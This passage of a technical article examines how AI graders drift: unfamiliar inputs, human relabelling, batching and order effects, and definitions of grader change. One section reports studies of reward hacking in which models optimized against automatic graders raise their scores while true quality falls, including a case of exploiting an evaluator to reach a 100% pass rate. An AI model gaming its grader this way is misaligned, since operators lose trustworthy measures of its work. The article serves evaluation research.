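| Base models without this training: newer answers minus older ones | −3.5 | −4.7 to −2.7 |
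| Training on newer answers instead: effect on newer answers | +4.1 | +0.3 to +7.6 |
| Training on newer answers instead: effect on older answers | −1.1 | −3.3 to +2.1 |

The newer pairs were probably harder for any model to grade, though the paper takes the losses in the top row as evidence that the graders are not future-proof. The base models, which had never trained on the older answers, lost about as much.

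The bottom two rows are better evidence that familiarity matters, because training on newer answers improved grading of newer answers and slightly worsened grading of older ones. An operator who tested the retrained grader only on old anchors would, on average, see it do slightly worse and might reject it even though it is better suited to current answers.

The size of the effect depends on the subject. On multiple-choice questions from many fields, graders trained on older answers lost only 0.1 to 1.8 points. Accuracy here means finding the correct final answer, so the study doesn't show how quickly graders stop agreeing with people on matters such as tone.

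A grader can be more accurate on questions it saw in training. One of the larger graders chose correctly on 77% of new pairs of answers to problems from its training data, but on only 69% of pairs for other problems. Anchors that reuse training questions would therefore overstate its accuracy on live traffic.

### Refreshing the human labels

To detect a loss of validity, an operator needs people to label a random sample of current items without seeing the grader's scores. Mixing in some old items, also without their earlier labels, helps to identify the cause:

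| Grader's scores on old items | Agreement with today's labels, old items | Agreement with today's labels, new items | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Higher or lower | Higher or lower | The grader changed |
| Same | Same | Lower | Loss of validity |
| Same | Lower | Lower | People changed their standard |

More than one of these can happen at once, so the operator should look at the size of each change.

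An operator needs about 200 labeled items from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in agreement from 90% to 80%, with a 5% false alarm rate. Detecting a smaller fall takes many more. If the operator oversamples a new kind of item, they need to weight the results to reflect its true share of traffic.

Agreement also depends on the input mix. Suppose a grader agrees with people on 95% of easy items and 75% of hard ones. If the share of hard items rises from 50% to 70%, agreement falls from 85% to 81%, although the grader is as reliable as before on each type. The operator can standardize agreement to a fixed mix, as with average scores. Having two people label some of the items also helps, because people may agree less with each other on the new items too.

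The labels have to come from people. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a test of graders of computer code in which people labeled 15 folders and a model labeled another 39. A grader that makes the same mistakes as that model would appear accurate on those 39. For a similar reason, an operator who uses fresh labels to revise the prompt needs other labels to test the revision.

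### When the grader's scores decide what it sees next

Companies use graders to improve their systems as well as to monitor them. They may train a chatbot to get high scores, generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score, or edit the chatbot's prompt until its score rises. Each method favors both good answers and answers that the grader overrates.

Suppose every answer a chatbot can write has a true quality of 70, and the grader's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. The operator generates several answers to each question and shows the user the one with the highest score:

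| Answers generated | Average score of the chosen answer | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 70 |
| 4 | 75.1 | 70 |
| 16 | 78.8 | 70 |
| 64 | 81.7 | 70 |

The score rises by almost 12 points while quality stays the same. If quality also varied with a standard deviation of 5, independently of the errors, choosing among 16 answers would raise the score by 12.5 points and quality by 6.2. In this simple model, the real share of the gain is

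variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of errors)

More selection therefore always brings some real improvement in the model, but a smaller one than the score suggests.

In practice, quality can fall even as the grader's scores rise. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimized an AI system against a reward model, a model trained to predict which outputs people prefer. As optimization continued, the reward kept rising, but true performance peaked and then fell. They measured true performance with a second reward model standing in for people, so the study shows how two automatic scores can diverge, and only indirectly how human opinion would change.

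The same pattern appears with other standards. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained with an automatic reward to answer legal questions. Between training steps 15 and 45, the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 separate questions fell from 50% to 33%. Across 320 questions answered before and after training, 141 answers went from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a 2026 paper by Wahi in which exploiting the evaluator raised the pass rate on 47 contract-analysis cases from 68.1% to 100%.

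The earlier methods can't reveal this inflation by themselves. The grader still gives old anchors the same scores. Adjusting for topic or length doesn't help if the selected answers are overrated within every type, and a second AI grader may share the first one's errors.

An operator can measure the inflation by having people label a random sample of the answers that survived selection. These labels can be used to estimate the false-pass rate, the share of truly failed work that the grader passes. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) proposes this rate as a direct measure of how far a grader has drifted from the real goal. If people fail 40 of 100 selected answers and the grader passes 30 of those 40, its false-pass rate is 75%.

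If the selection is mild, a labeled sample can also help predict the real gain. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) used human ratings of 480 news summaries to predict how much favoring the high-scoring summaries among 1,120 others would improve human ratings. With one AI grader, adding a second-order term to the prediction reduced its average error by about a quarter. The test covers only one collection of summaries and mild selection, so it is weak evidence about a system trained against its grader for weeks.

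The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the grader on new human feedback slows the divergence, but that each round helps less than the last.

### Scores that depend on other items

People's standards can shift with what they have recently seen. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed people a series of dots and asked which were blue. When blue dots became rare, people began to call purple dots blue. The same thing happened with threatening faces and unethical requests, even when the researchers warned participants about the effect and paid them to resist it.

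If a grader behaved this way, a chatbot could become less rude while the share of replies flagged as rude hardly fell. But Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point to a large body of research showing the opposite effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* reports that telling people whether each answer was right can determine which effect appears. These results don't establish which effect, if either, an AI grader would show.

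The order in which items are graded also affects their scores. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (Wang and Pananjady, 2022) cites research on figure skating in which performing one place later raised a skater's percentile by 2% on average. In the paper's model, a score depends on the item's position and on its rank among the items the evaluator has already seen. Under this model, an unchanged evaluator can give the same performance different scores in different competitions.

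Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, a preprint from October, add carry-over to the many-facet model described earlier. For every item after a grader's first, the part of severity that varies from item to item is

severity on this item = ρ × quality of the previous item + random variation

A good item makes the grader stricter on the next one if ρ is positive and more lenient if ρ is negative. The model also lets discrimination vary smoothly over the sequence, so it can describe a grader who warms up and later tires. It was designed for human raters and needs a record of the order in which each rater graded the items.

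Suppose ρ is 0.3, there is no random variation, and the next item's log-odds of passing would normally be 0.5, a 62% chance. After an item of quality 2, severity rises by 0.6 and the chance of passing falls to 48%. After an item of quality −2, severity falls by 0.6 and the chance rises to 75%.

Carry-over can also hide part of an improvement. If every answer improves by 1 logit, the previous answer is also 1 logit better, so severity rises by 0.3 and the scores reflect an improvement of only 0.7. The inputs have made the grader stricter, although ρ hasn't changed.

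### One item per call removes carry-over

An AI grader has no access to earlier calls unless the operator or provider adds their content to the new prompt. If each call contains only the instructions and one item, the previous item can't affect the verdict, apart from tiny rounding effects on shared servers. Grading many items in one prompt or one long conversation lets other items affect a verdict, because the model processes those items and its own earlier verdicts before it writes the next one.

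In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026), three AI graders each judged the same 30 research proposals in 200 different orders, with all 30 in one prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance, a gap of 6.4 points (95% interval 3.9 to 8.9).

Part of that gap may be arithmetic. Each proposal appears once per order, so an acceptance leaves one fewer of the proposals that the grader tends to accept. Even if every proposal always got the same verdict, the acceptance rate would be 1/29, or 3.4 points, lower after an acceptance than after a rejection. The remaining 3 or so points could be real carry-over, and the paper says only that the pattern suggests such an effect.

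A stronger test grades the same item alongside different items. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in the October preprint *Judged in Company*, had five small open-weight models grade 2,000 items per task, individually and in random batches of 25. For harmful comments and short student answers, moving the items to new random batches changed 11% to 22% of decisions, while renaming the items or rewording the instructions changed 4% to 8%. On an easier task, deciding whether a review was positive, new batches changed only 3% to 4%.

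Batching hardly changed how well the scores ranked items against human labels, because the scores moved in both directions. But the average score could still shift a lot. Gemma 4 flagged 49% of comments as harmful when it graded them individually and 31% when it graded them in batches. An operator who began batching comments to save money would see the share flagged as harmful fall by 18 percentage points, even if the comments were the same.

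The order of the neighboring items and the item's own position explained most of the differences between batches, but the choice of items in the batch also mattered. A change in the input mix could therefore alter the scores of items that haven't changed. Xie and Alanwar cite a more direct test by Nuo Chen and colleagues (2024), which placed relevant or irrelevant documents before a fixed set of documents. Language models rated the fixed documents lower after relevant documents than after irrelevant ones.

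Grading each batch in several orders and taking a majority vote is a weak remedy. With nine orders, 52% to 60% of the disagreements between batches remained, despite nine times as much grading. Smaller batches didn't solve the problem either. With five items per prompt, 9% to 16% of decisions still differed from individual grading.

Grading items one at a time need not cost much more than grading them in batches if the provider discounts repeated text. Suppose the instructions take 2,000 tokens (the fragments of text providers charge for), each item takes 200, and repeated instructions cost a tenth of the normal price. Grading one item per call then costs the equivalent of 400 full-price input tokens per item. Batches of 25 without the discount would cost 280 per item, and single-item calls without the discount would cost 2,200.

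Grading one item per call makes verdicts independent of one another, but not necessarily more accurate. When these verdicts differed from the majority verdict over 15 batches, the majority verdict matched the human label more often in four of ten combinations of model and task.

### Do these count as grader changes?

By one definition, a grader stays the same as long as its response function, which maps an item and its context to a grade, stays fixed. The same item batched with different items is therefore a new input. An operator can test whether the grader has changed by sending exactly the same prompt again, which requires no human labels. The definition also separates the grader from the grading standard, so a downloaded model that nobody has touched doesn't count as changed when a committee revises its marking policy.

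Its weakness is that "context" can become too broad. If context included the server that handled the request, a fault at the provider would count as an input change. A workable limit is to count only the text the operator sends, which the operator can record and resend.

The opposing view is that people use a score because it stands in for a judgment they would have made themselves. A grader that gives every item a 7 has a fixed response function but is useless. If a grader agreed with people on 90% of items in March and 70% in June, its scores have become less useful to the people who rely on them, even though its anchor scores are the same. But agreement can also fall because the items are harder or people have changed their minds, so a fall in agreement doesn't show that the grader is at fault.

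The choice of definition affects what an operator does next:

| Situation | Anchors graded individually | Agreement on current items | Useful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| New grader version | Usually change | May rise or fall | Rescore old items, then recalibrate or restore the old version |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Stay the same | Falls | Label current items and revise the grader |
| Selection on the grader's errors | Stay the same | Usually falls | Judge progress by human labels |
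| New neighbors in a batch | Stay the same | May rise or fall | Grade one item per call |

Restoring an earlier version of the grader helps only if the grader has started to score the same inputs differently. If customers have started to use new slang, the old version may misread it too. The type of change also determines which records to correct. After a version change, the operator has to put the old and new scores on one scale. If new inputs have made an unchanged grader's scores less valid, the scores on familiar items can stand, but those on the new kinds of item need checking.

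The distinction can also matter in a contract. A provider that promises to keep a model fixed can keep that promise even if the model can't grade next year's chats accurately. A customer who needs continued accuracy should therefore ask for a minimum level of agreement with human labels on current items.

The fixed response function is the more useful definition for diagnosis, because it helps the operator decide whether to look for a fault in the grader or in its inputs. It isn't enough for deciding whether to keep using the scores. For example, an operator who withholds chatbot answers that score below 6 also needs to know whether people would still reject those answers.

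Operators who grade in batches also have to decide where to put their anchors. If the anchors share a prompt with live items, their scores can move when the live items change, which looks like a change in the grader. If the anchors always get their own prompt, in the same order, they test the grader fairly, but operators can't use them to see how live items affect the scores of items graded alongside them. Scoring the same anchors both ways separates this effect from a change in the grader.
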